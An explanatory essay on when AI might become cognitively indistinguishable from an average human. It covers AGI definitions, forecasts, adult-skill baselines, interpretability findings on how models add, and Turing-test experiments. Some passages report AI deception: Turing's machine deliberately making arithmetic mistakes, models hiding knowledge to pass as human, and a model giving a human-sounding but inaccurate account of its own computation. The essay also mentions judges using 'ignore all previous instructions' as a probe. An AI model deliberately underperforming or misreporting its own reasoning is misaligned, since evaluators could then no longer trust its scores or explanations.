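# AI cognitively indistinguishable from an average human: when it might arrive and what it would show about the human mind

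## What the claim says

Human-level artificial intelligence is the idea that a machine could match a person across the whole range of thinking. A strong version holds that AI systems, and the robots they control, will one day match a typical person so closely that no test of thinking could tell the two apart. It also holds that this match would reveal something about human cognition, above all its limits. Someone can accept the forecast without accepting this inference about human cognition.

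Whether an AI is indistinguishable from a human depends on who is judging and what counts as a failure. Suppose a machine does a clerk's job at a builders' merchant for a month. It answers suppliers' emails, finds duplicate invoices, calms customers on the phone in a synthetic voice, uses a robot body to count boxes of hinges in the stockroom, and adapts when the firm changes its delivery forms. A supplier who only sees the emails may not notice a difference. A customer on the phone has more to go on, such as pauses, tone and how the machine responds to interruptions, and a colleague in the stockroom has more still. If the machine gets through the month's invoices in four minutes, the judges also have to decide whether being much faster than the clerk counts as a failure to match her.

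A large language model (LLM) would handle the emails and the talking. An LLM is a neural network, a very large web of adjustable numbers, which engineers train on huge amounts of text, and often images and sound, to predict what comes next. They then train it further to answer and act. Nobody writes down the rules by which it answers. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies a model picks up in training "arrive inscrutable to us". George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a Scientific American article of September 2026, reports the argument of Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, that a system needs both grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world to predict the next word well.

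To process the invoices, the model needs access to the firm's accounting software. An AI agent is a model that engineers have connected to tools like this so that it can carry out a task over many steps. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) contrasts agents with ordinary chatbots, which wait for instructions. The hinge task requires a learned robot controller, a neural network that takes in camera images and readings from the robot's joints and sends commands to its motors. Engineers train it on recorded movements or through practice, so programmers don't have to specify each motion in advance.

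Researchers use benchmarks to compare such systems. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, often accompanied by a human baseline, which is the score that a stated group of people reached under stated conditions. ARC-AGI-3, for example, puts a system into unfamiliar puzzle environments without instructions and measures how efficiently it works out what to do. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it when run inside a layer of software suited to OpenAI's models, and 62.7% inside a neutral one, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The score therefore reflects both the model and the software around it, and it doesn't directly measure performance on tasks outside the set, such as dealing with angry customers.

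### A word that has slipped

The target of these benchmarks is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with competence across the range of human cognitive tasks. People differ on how capable an AI must be to qualify. In the 1990s, according to Musser, AGI was the term used by a small group of researchers who wanted to build "real thinking machines", which the wider field considered crankish. They expected machines to surpass the human level eventually and attached no special importance to it; one of them, Ben Goertzel, calls it "an arbitrary point". Since then many people have used AGI for something well above human ability, or for consciousness, or even for having a soul.

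Musser's remedy is to separate generality from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first LLMs were general but barely articulate. This distinction leaves room for Agüera y Arcas's view that AGI came several years ago, when machines "started to have language". Joscha Bach, another of the AGI pioneers, is talking about the same machines but thinks AGI has not come yet, because a truly intelligent system would not need the whole internet to learn. His objection is about sample efficiency, which is how little experience a learner needs to acquire a skill. The claim about the average human involves both generality and level, since the machine has to be about as general as a person and about as good.

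In late 2026, people looking at the same systems disagree by decades about when AI becomes cognitively indistinguishable from an average human. After the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI "has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither specified a definition or a test. A few months earlier, a panel of AI experts had put the middle of its estimates at 2050.

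### Five parts

The claim contains a date, a person to compare the AI with, a scope, a standard of sameness and an inference about human minds. Changing any of these changes what would make the claim true.

People in the field call the date a timeline, a word that IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* lists among AI's buzzwords. Careful forecasters spread their bets over many years, and what reaches the newspapers is usually a median forecast. The phrase has two meanings. For a single forecaster it is the year by which she gives a 50% chance that the thing will have happened; for a group it is the middle answer when one lines all the answers up. The experts' 2050 comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing survey whose results appear in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Around that year lies a wide spread,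 with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. There is also a condition on it. The organisers asked for the year on the assumption that most of the panel will agree, at some time before 2100, that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that assumption an 80% chance. Multiply the two and the chance of AGI by 2050 comes out nearer 40% than 50%. (This is rough, since the medians of two separate questions do not strictly multiply.)

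Definitions of human-level AI also differ in which humans they use as the standard. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and the researchers checked, collects the definitions in circulation. In one chapter, the report defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a term often used in expert surveys, as the ability to do most human professions "at least as well as a typical human", but its summary defines HLMI as outperforming people at every task. Other definitions in the report use a well-educated adult as the standard, or the best professionals in every field. The expert panel's date of 2050 is for a system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

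AGI forecasts are not necessarily too late for the claim about the average human, even though the average human looks like an easy target next to these. People acquire abilities in a roughly fixed order, but machines need not follow it. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) observes that for humans arithmetic is the foundation of deeper mathematics, while language models had won medals at international mathematics competitions and the leading models of 2025 still got long additions wrong. Researchers call such an uneven ability profile "jagged". A machine with this profile could outdo most accountants and still be a poor replacement for a clerk, even if the profile looks jagged only by human standards. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* points out that humans are uneven too, with adaptable reasoning but a skull that limits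 how much they can store, and that they seem even to themselves because they set the standard.

The claim's scope depends on whether physical skills count. The British mathematician Alan Turing thought they should not. In the test he proposed in 1950, now known as the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with hidden partners and says which of them is human. Turing wrote in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that typed messages have the advantage of drawing "a fairly sharp line" between a person's physical and intellectual capacities, since nobody would think a machine more intelligent for wearing artificial skin. The expert panel's definition, which refers to non-physical occupations, draws the line in much the same place. Others think physical skills should count. In November 2026 Elon Musk announced, in reply to a post about a famous problem in pure mathematics, that superintelligence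 had arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun answered that cars still cannot drive themselves in all conditions and that robots cannot match what an untrained eight-year-old can do, as El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports. Musk was referring to mathematics and LeCun to physical tasks, so neither remark refutes the other.

### Three kinds of sameness, in one sum

The word "indistinguishable" covers at least three different relations between a machine and a person. They are easiest to see in a simple task, such as the addition problem in Turing's sample dialogue. The judge asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and the hidden partner pauses for about thirty seconds before answering 105,621.

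The right answer is 105,721. The reply is 100 too low, which is what you get if you forget to carry the one from the tens column to the hundreds. Turing doesn't comment on the mistake, but later in the paper he considers the objection that a judge could unmask any machine by its "deadly accuracy" at arithmetic. He replies that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose. A pocket calculator gives 105,721 at once. A person with a pencil works from right to left, takes half a minute, and sometimes forgets to carry. A machine posing as a person calculates the exact answer instantly, waits, and sometimes changes a digit before it replies.

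A machine is behaviourally indistinguishable from a person if judges cannot tell the two apart by what they say or do, over a stated channel and duration and with a stated kind of judge. The masked machine passes this test for typed sums in a short conversation with a judge who is not tracking its pauses and mistakes. The calculator fails at the first question. All the conditions matter, because a judge who collected a thousand sums from the masked machine might find that its pauses were too regular, or that it made mistakes in columns where people seldom do.

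An ability match means that the machine does at least as well as the comparison person on every cognitive ability tested, whether or not it could pass for a person. The calculator has this on a test of nothing but sums, but fails if the test adds one question about Shakespeare. A measured ability match also depends on the machine performing as well as it can. The masked machine can add perfectly, but a tester who marks its answers will score it below its real ability. Like the calculator, the clerk's replacement that finishes the invoices in four minutes has an ability match but could not pass for a person, because it works too fast.

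A mechanism match means that a machine reaches its answers by the same kind of internal process as a person. Neither machine does this. An engineer who wanted a mechanism match would have to build a machine that adds column by column and keeps the carried digit in a memory that sometimes fails, so that it gets sums wrong when it loses the digit and nobody needs to program the mistakes in.

The distinction between giving the same answers as a person and reaching them the same way has practical importance for LLMs. Multi-digit addition is easy for people because they have a procedure, carrying. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) says that a language model must either follow that procedure or find another route. It also cites earlier work in which a very small network learned to carry, so the technology doesn't rule out the human method. Larger models trained on ordinary text seem to have found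 other routes. Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out the last digit exactly, and the two combine to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described carrying the one. They think it learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without that help. A judge who asked the model to show its working would therefore have heard the human method, even though the model had used a different one.

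*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) describes another way of adding, found in three mid-sized models. The models represent each number as a point on a helix, a line that climbs as it winds around, and add by something like turning the hand of a clock, where three hours after eleven is two. All of this evidence comes from fairly small models doing short sums, and Anthropic warns that its research method captures only a fraction of what the network computes. Still, the evidence shows that a model can reach a right answer by a process unlike the one taught in school and give a human-sounding explanation for it.

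Wrong answers can also show how a model differs from a person. Bie and colleagues gave a range of models pairs of numbers to add, with a hundred problems at each length from one digit to a hundred. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew for every model except one that could run its own calculations in code, and even that one made some errors. Many of the individual mistakes look like a tired person's. The model shifts one number sideways before adding, or it carries from a column that adds up to 9 or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. Together, these shifting and carrying errors account for 87.9% of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% of GPT-5's. But the overall pattern is odd. GPT-5 did better when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, probably because its software cuts long numbers into blocks of three digits before the network receives them. A person with a pencil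 has no obvious reason to find 60 digits easier than 61. The carrying errors also cluster in columns that add up to 9 or 10. The tens column in Turing's sum comes to 12, so these models would probably not often make the slip he wrote down for his imaginary player. Bie and colleagues think that tools or special training could fix the arithmetic, and newer models may well do better. This matters for the claim because a long enough test of behaviour starts to pick up differences of mechanism that a short chat does not.

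Differences of this kind may go beyond arithmetic. In people, language is a distinct faculty. Some patients with brain damage can no longer speak or understand words but can still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas says in Musser's article that LLMs have no clean separation between linguistic and reasoning abilities. If he is right, a model could talk and reason as well as the clerk but be organised quite differently inside.

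How much that matters depends on what one wants from the match. Turing considered the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called the objection "a very strong one" but set it aside, reasoning that if a machine played the game well enough, there would be no need to worry about it. That seems fair for his purpose, since he wanted to know whether machines could do what thinkers do. But his answer does not support the remaining part of the claim, the inference about human minds. A calculator shows that adding does not require a human brain, but nobody can learn from it how people add or why they drop carries. The masked machine is an even worse guide to human limits, because its limits are whatever its programmer guessed human limits to be. Drawing a conclusion about the clerk's mind from "no test tells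 them apart" requires a mechanism match, or an argument that the tests were long and varied enough to substitute for one.

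## Who the average human is

Definitions of human-level AI use people as a standard who are not quite the average human, and who differ from one another more than the definitions' wording suggests.

Müller and Bostrom (2016) coined the term HLMI for a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. A machine would qualify if it could do the work of most professions at least as well as a typical human. One of the experts surveyed replied that they could not say what a typical human was. This is a fair complaint, because a typical human has never practised most professions. If the comparison were with an untrained person attempting surgery, a machine could match them without being able to perform surgery. Müller and Bostrom presumably meant a typical surgeon, who is much harder to match. They also came to think that they should have explained "most",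 which can mean most of the professions on a list or the professions that most working people do.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) avoids the surgeon problem by comparing the machine only with people who have the skill in question. Its "Competent AGI" level requires a system to reach at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. On English writing, for example, the system is compared with adults who are literate and fluent in English. (The level below, "Emerging", requires only that it equal or slightly beat an unskilled human.) The comparison group therefore changes with every task. Reaching the median in bookkeeping, translation or programming is a modest achievement, but nobody reaches it in most skilled tasks, because nobody has learned most of them. *Definitional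 alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also objects that the link between percentiles and levels needs further specification. One open question is how much skill a person needs to be included in the sample, since the median of everyone who has ever kept accounts is surely lower than the median of those who do it for a living.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the well-educated adult as its standard. It tests a system on ten broad mental abilities and counts a score of 100% as AGI. Its section on limitations describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything the tests cover, someone rarer than the graduate that "well-educated" suggests. The standard excludes the kind of specialised know-how people sell, and it is not meant to represent the combined knowledge of all educated people.

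For a basic ability such as reading or arithmetic, the typical human is the lowest bar, the median skilled adult is higher, and Hendrycks and colleagues' well-educated adult, who has mastered all such abilities, is the highest. For professional work, the median skilled adult is a higher bar than the well-educated adult. A well-educated adult need not know how to audit a company, but the median adult who is skilled at auditing is an auditor. A machine could therefore meet Hendrycks and colleagues' standard but not reach Morris and colleagues' "Competent" level, or the reverse.

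### What ordinary adults can do

The best evidence on ordinary adults comes from the Survey of Adult Skills, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs about once a decade. The latest round tested 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries, according to Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education and skills. It covered literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving, which means solving problems that may change while one works on them. According to the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*, the average scores on scales from 0 to 500 were 260 for literacy, 263 for numeracy and 251 for adaptive problem solving, and adults fell into levels as follows.

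| Level | Literacy | Numeracy | Adaptive problem solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 8.9% | 8.6% | 7.7% |
| 1 | 17.1% | 16.3% | 21.5% |
| 2 | 31.4% | 30.6% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 30.9% | 30.6% | 27.3% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 12.2% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 1.7% | no such level |

Counting up from the lowest level, the median adult is at Level 2 on all three tests. Adults at this level can navigate a simple website of several pages, draw an inference from nearby pieces of information, and read a stacked bar chart. If a problem changes while they are working on it, they can cope as long as the change is obvious and only one thing changes at a time. Weighing long texts that contradict each other requires Level 3, which fewer than half of adults reach. If the clerk is a median adult, she will manage when the firm redesigns its delivery form, but she may well struggle if the new form also conflicts with a supplier's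 contract and nobody has pointed this out.

In 2021 the OECD asked 11 computer scientists to judge, without running the tests, whether the AI of the day could answer the literacy and numeracy questions if engineers had up to a year and a million dollars to adapt it. They disagreed on numeracy, so the organisers brought in four more experts, who specialised in mathematical reasoning in AI. According to the OECD's *Is education losing the race with technology*, AI could potentially outperform 90% of adults in literacy and between 57% and 88% in numeracy. The experts expected it to solve both tests completely by 2026.

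These are opinions from before ChatGPT about what a hypothetical project might achieve, but they have probably held up. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues, using different questions, gave GPT-5 full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing. The median adult is likely already behind AI on the school-like skills the survey measures, and the remaining differences lie mostly in other abilities.

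### Whose score counts

The same test can give very different human baselines, depending on whether they measure the average person or a group's combined results. ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark in the series that includes ARC-AGI-3, sets puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. When the organisers tried it on people, the average tester scored about 60%, yet at least two people solved each task. To see how this can happen, suppose five people attempt five puzzles and each solves a different set of three. Their average is 60%, but every puzzle can still have three solvers. A machine that scored 80% on ARC-AGI-2 would be well above the average tester and well below the testers' combined results, so a headline could describe it as either above or below "human performance".

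The choice of country matters about as much. In the OECD survey the average Chilean scored 218 in literacy, which is Level 1, and the average Finn 296, which is Level 3, so a machine that matched the average Chilean would read far worse than the average Finn. Adults with upper secondary education scored 43 points higher in literacy than those without it, and tertiary graduates scored another 33 points higher. But the OECD's *PIAAC proficiency in key information processing skills among adults* notes that many people with similar schooling have markedly different skills. The survey sample represents 673 million people by Schleicher's count, less than a tenth of the world's population, and includes nobody over 65. The survey therefore gives no comparable figure for the average human being, only for the average working-age adult in a group of mostly rich countries.

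The baseline also changes over time. The OECD's *Adult skills in literacy and numeracy declining or stagnating* (2024) found that in most countries the weakest tenth of adults had become worse at reading while the strongest tenth had improved. A machine could therefore come to outperform more of the weaker readers without improving.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for collecting a human baseline. Testers should give a large sample of people the same tasks as the AI, with the same instructions, answer format and access to tools. They can then calculate the percentage of the sample that the AI beats on each ability. The sample should represent adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, because the abilities that matter in real situations usually develop fully only in adulthood and with formal education.

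The rules on conditions are hard to fault, but the rule on schooling raises the standard by excluding a group that scores far lower than the rest. The result is closer to the average school-leaver than to the average human. The rule on tools is also harder to apply than it looks. Burnell and colleagues want to test an AI system together with its built-in tools, though they admit that this resembles calling a person more intelligent because she has a calculator. Psychologists usually test people without a calculator, but a clerk at work has one, along with a search engine and a colleague at the next desk. The person the machine has to match at work is therefore considerably more capable than the same person in a test room.

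### Average at ten things at once

Suppose ten separate abilities have been carefully measured in the population, and the scores on each follow a bell curve. We can call a person average at something if she scores within half a standard deviation of the mean. The standard deviation measures how spread out scores are. On the literacy test it is 55 points, so average readers would score between about 232 and 288. By this definition, about 38% of people are average on any one ability.

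If the abilities were independent, so that being good at one told you nothing about the others, the share of people who are average on two would be 0.38 times 0.38, or about 15%. For all ten one multiplies ten times:

0.383¹⁰ ≈ 0.00007

That is about 7 people in 100,000. A mid-sized town might have a handful of thoroughly average residents.

Adults who struggle with one of the survey's tests usually struggle with the others. On average, 26% of adults score at Level 1 or below in literacy, 25% in numeracy and 29% in problem solving. If these abilities were independent, about 2% of adults would score that low on all three. The OECD's *Do Adults Have the Skills They Need to Thrive* puts the actual figure at 18%, not far from the maximum possible of 25%.

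Correlation between abilities raises the share of people who are average at all ten. Someone who is average at reading is then more likely than a randomly chosen person to be average at arithmetic, so the second number in the multiplication is larger than 0.38. The share would be 38% if all ten abilities were perfectly correlated, but it rises slowly as the correlation increases. If every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5 (where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one), and one common factor lies behind them all, the share is about 5 in 10,000. With correlations of 0.8, which would be very high, it is still just under 1 in 100.

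Although an average describes a population well, almost no one in the population fits it, because most people are noticeably good or bad at something. A machine that scored exactly at the median on all ten abilities would have one of the rarest profiles, and anyone who knew it well might find that odd.

Being as good as most humans at everything is much more demanding than being as good as the average human at everything. Burnell and colleagues say that a system scoring above the median on all their abilities can match at least 50% of the human sample. This is true of each ability separately, but not of all ten together. If the abilities have correlations of 0.5, only 1 person in 11 is below the median on all ten, so a machine at the median would equal or beat only that share of people on everything. Everyone else could outdo it on at least one ability. To equal or beat half the population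 on every ability at once, the machine would need to be at roughly the 86th percentile on each.

### How wide the human range is

These distinctions would matter little to a forecast if people were so alike that a machine that matched one of them would match everybody a few months later. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that we picture the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee as roughly equal to the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein, when the human gap is tiny by any objective measure, such as neurons, brain structure or the amount of evolution required. The blogger Scott Alexander sets out this argument in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, on Slate Star Codex. He writes that if AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it might for all we know reach the level of an ordinary person on January 1, 2040 and Einstein on January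 2.

Katja Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, rejected the inference with an analogy to a yard of nearly identical rocket cars, some of which do hundreds of miles an hour while others can barely crawl. A slow car with a broken fuel tank already contains nearly all the design work of a fast one, and mending it takes an afternoon. The similarity between the slow and fast cars therefore doesn't show that someone building a new car will soon make it fast once it can crawl. Doing so might still take two centuries of engineering.

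Human brains may be like this. Each generation brings new harmful mutations and natural selection removes them. If mutations cause much of the variation in intelligence, the balance between these two processes determines how much people vary. This would be true however hard it was to design a better brain, so the similarity of human brains is little evidence of how long engineers will need to get from a dull mind to a brilliant one. Grace adds that a dead brain can closely resemble a living one, yet AI passed the level of a dead human years ago and did not quickly surpass living people. Her argument removes a reason for expecting AI to cross the human range quickly, but it doesn't show that the crossing will be slow.

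Grace found that chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best. Yudkowsky had convinced Alexander that the distance from a mouse to an ordinary person is much greater than the distance from an ordinary person to Einstein, but Grace's finding changed Alexander's mind about how strong the evidence was. He was puzzled that chess programs had taken so long, because if Yudkowsky were right, machines shouldn't need decades to cover the shorter distance.

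Alexander tried several explanations. Perhaps brains are so specialised for other things that people play chess in a roundabout way, like a girl whose powerful computer can run only Minecraft, so she has to build a calculator out of the game's blocks. Good players would then use more of their brain's capacity than bad ones, and chess skill would vary widely even among similar brains. But driving consists of spotting objects and moving around them, which is close to what brains evolved to do, and his impression was that self-driving cars had also stalled somewhere between the worst human drivers and the best. Or perhaps machines are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. Self-driving cars, for example, judged distances superbly but handled ice and stray animals badly. This explanation seems right but incomplete, though Alexander was surprised that these strengths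 and weaknesses so often averaged out within the human range.

Alexander's remaining suggestion is that the human range is enormous. On an imaginary scale where a mouse scores 10 and a chimpanzee 20, the slowest human might score 50, an ordinary one 100 and Einstein 200, so most of the distance to Einstein would lie within the human range. He offers brain size as a very weak check. In one sample of 46 men, brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, against 275 to 500 for chimpanzees. The 450 cubic centimetre spread among the men is somewhat smaller than the gap of at least 550 between the smallest of them and a chimpanzee, but similar in scale. A wide range need not mean slow progress. Alexander reasons that if evolution produced such a spread in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists.

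The other cases don't settle how quickly AI crosses the range of human ability, partly because the answer depends on the starting point. In 1997 the best Go program beat an eleven-year-old who had given it a large handicap. In September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, but by March 2016 one had defeated Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one. Go programs took nearly twenty years to get from beating a child to beating a champion, or six months if we count only professionals. Recent language models have improved faster than chess programs did, at least in some areas. On Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, GPT-4, from 2023, scored 4 out of 10 for mathematics, and GPT-5, two years later, scored 10. These scores don't show what share of people each model outperformed, so they are only a rough sign of a quick crossing. Both models scored zero for storing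 new long-term memories. Progress on driving has also been slow, if LeCun's complaint about self-driving cars is fair.

The evidence from individual skills is against the idea that human ability is a narrow band that every machine crosses almost instantly. The crossing took decades in chess and may have taken a couple of years in school mathematics. Yudkowsky's argument, however, concerns general intelligence, which progress at chess or Go doesn't test directly. The date when a machine matches the average human on every ability depends on the slowest crossing, and nobody has yet been able to time the crossing for abilities where machines are still below the human range.

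## What it takes to be indistinguishable

A judge can also compare a machine with a person by talking to both and deciding which is the person, without measuring any ability separately. The Turing test is the oldest proposal of this kind.

### Turing's game

In the game Turing described in 1950, a man and a woman sit out of sight and answer typed questions from an interrogator, who has to work out which of them is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" when a machine takes the man's place. His paper isn't consistent about whether the machine should pretend to be a woman or simply a human being. Most later versions have it pretend to be human.

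The machine's rival in this game is a human impostor. If interrogators see through the man in 60 games out of 100, a machine that they also see through in 60 games has done as well as he did. Turing predicted that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. By 1952 he was more cautious, and said that it would take at least 100 years for a machine to pass. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, complain that people have mistaken the earlier forecast for the pass mark. The organisers of an event for the 60th anniversary of Turing's death used it to announce that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed. Its developers had given it the character of a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which probably made the judges more forgiving.

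Turing called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion". His argument is mostly that we should judge people and machines by the same standard. Nobody can feel another person's thoughts, and we credit each other with thinking because of how we talk and behave. Turing called this a "polite convention". If a machine could converse as well as a person, he saw no good reason to exclude it from that convention.

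Turing compared the imitation game to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line of a sonnet. The candidate replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the candidate says that nobody wants to be compared to one. A machine that only played back a recording of the sonnet couldn't answer the first question. Turing thought a machine that kept giving such answers would have to contain something more impressive than a recording.

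### Why a machine has to hide its strengths

A machine succeeds in the game by resembling a person, so ability beyond a person's counts against it. Suppose a judge asks a machine and a human clerk for the Finnish word for "hinge" and the date of the Battle of Lepanto. If the machine answers both correctly within two seconds and the clerk says she has no idea, the judge can tell which one is the machine.

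The machine in Turing's imitation game only had to hide its skill at arithmetic, which it did by making deliberate mistakes. A modern language model also has to claim not to know most of what it could explain, and make some spelling mistakes. Those mistakes must be plausible, because someone who misspells "hinge" but knows the exact date of the Battle of Lepanto would also seem suspicious.

A machine can therefore be as capable as a person and still fail the test. It can also pass while lacking an ability, if no judge asks about that ability or if the character it plays has an excuse for lacking it, as the boy played by the Goostman chatbot had for his poor English. A pass is evidence only about the abilities that the judges' questions required. A failure is harder to interpret unless someone checks whether the machine was identified because it showed too little knowledge or too much.

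### A thousand short conversations

The best-known recent claim that machines have passed the Turing test comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), which circulated as a preprint in 2025. Each judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human competing with the machine. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained.

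The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules. Jones and Bergen told the language models to convince the judge that they were human, and gave them some recent news and the instructions given to the human players. In some games they added a persona, asking the model to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The software delayed each reply according to its length. A machine's win rate is the share of its games in which the judge picked it as the human.

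| System | Students | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5's win rate doubled when it was given a persona to play, although the model and its knowledge were the same. Jones and Bergen don't think this undermines the result, because every AI system needs instructions of some kind and ELIZA consists entirely of instructions. They do think it shows that the models could not easily work out for themselves what would look human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear human but may be less able "to figure out what it would take".

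The bottom of the table shows the gap between passing the test and ability even more clearly. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a program some sixty years old that can only chat. Gullible judges may account for part of this, but the judges' reasons suggest many took ELIZA for a human because it didn't behave like their idea of an AI. For example, one thought an AI would not be so rude.

Turing had imagined questions about poetry, chess and sums. In the actual games, 61% of judges' conversations included small talk and half included questions about feelings, opinions, humour or experiences, while only 12% tested knowledge or reasoning. When judges explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the style of the writing. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or told the partner to ignore all previous instructions. Few judges tried this, and those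 who did may have been better judges anyway. Explanations that cited a partner's ignorance were among the most reliable. One judge correctly picked the human because that partner "didn't know something that any AI should know". Familiarity with chatbots made no consistent difference to accuracy.

These results are better evidence of whether GPT-4.5 can be charming for five minutes than of whether it can do the clerk's invoices. They also compare it with students, who were about 21 on average, and online workers, who were about 39, and neither group is a sample of ordinary adults. Jones and Bergen were free to choose its character, which they did after trying out five prompts. A machine's success at playing whichever kind of person it plays best is weaker evidence that it matches the typical person.

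### What a draw proves

Llama's overall rate of 56% looks close to a coin toss, and it is tempting to read this as proof that judges couldn't tell it from a person. Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that a machine wins 56 games out of 100. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of

0.56 ± 1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44 / 100) ≈ 0.56 ± 0.10

or about 46% to 66%. A true win rate of 50%, at which the judges might as well be guessing, is compatible with this. So is a true rate of 65%, at which they would be wrong about two times in three. The experiment has failed to detect a difference, which doesn't prove that there is none. There is also something perverse about a pass mark of "not significantly different from chance", because the fewer games one plays, the easier it is to reach.

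Jones and Bergen included ELIZA partly to deal with this problem. The judges recognised ELIZA far more often than chance, so they were paying attention and the set-up could reveal a clumsy machine. It could still have missed a subtler difference. In the five-minute games, students picked Llama as the human 45% of the time and online workers 65%, so its 56% average doesn't describe either group.

Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human over real people 73% of the time. Strictly speaking, that makes it distinguishable from a person, because a judge who always chose the partner who seemed *less* human would have been right in 73% of games. Jones and Bergen reply that people differ in how human they seem, too. If two real people played, the one with the livelier manner might also win most of the time. This reply seems right for any single conversation. It is weaker over hundreds of games in which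 the machine plays the same character, because judges who learned afterwards whether they had been right might start to recognise it. Jones and Bergen suggest giving judges that kind of practice in future experiments.

According to Jones and Bergen, the judges were comparing each partner with their own ideas of a human and an AI. A machine can fit a judge's idea of a human better than a person does. That idea will also change as people get used to such machines, so an unchanged system may pass one year and fail the next.

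### More time

The median conversation in these five-minute games had only eight messages, so Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment with fifteen-minute games. It included 205 online workers and 396 games, and GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Judges picked GPT-5 with the persona as the human in 59% of games, Llama with the persona in 56%, and ELIZA in 17%.

A difference too faint to notice in a short chat can be close to conclusive in a long one, provided that each exchange brings fresh evidence and the judge weighs it correctly. Suppose that what she sees in each exchange is 1.1 times as likely if she has the right idea of who is who as if she has it the wrong way round. She starts at even odds and multiplies by 1.1 after every exchange. After 5 exchanges the odds are 1.1⁵, or about 1.6 to 1, which makes her 62% sure. After 50 they are 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117 to 1, and she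 is 99% sure.

In the fifteen-minute games, the median conversation had 22 messages, or about 11 exchanges. By the same calculation, judges who picked up evidence at this rate should have been about 74% sure of the right answer. But they were right about GPT-5 in 41% of games, and those who exchanged more messages were no more accurate. Either the exchanges contained even less evidence than this, or the judges misread it. The calculation also implies that fifty exchanges of slightly misleading evidence would leave a judge 99% sure that the machine is the person.

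Temtsin and colleagues removed the time limit and got the opposite result. In their games at the University of Canterbury, the players sat in separate rooms, and the interrogator chatted on two laptops for as long as she liked before labelling one "COMPUTER" and the other "HUMAN". Only one interrogator in 37 games misidentified the machine, GPT-4-Turbo. They also staged Turing's original contest between a man and a woman, which hardly anyone does, and the interrogators were right in only 16 of 37 games. By Turing's own criterion the machine failed badly, since it fooled one interrogator while the men fooled 21.

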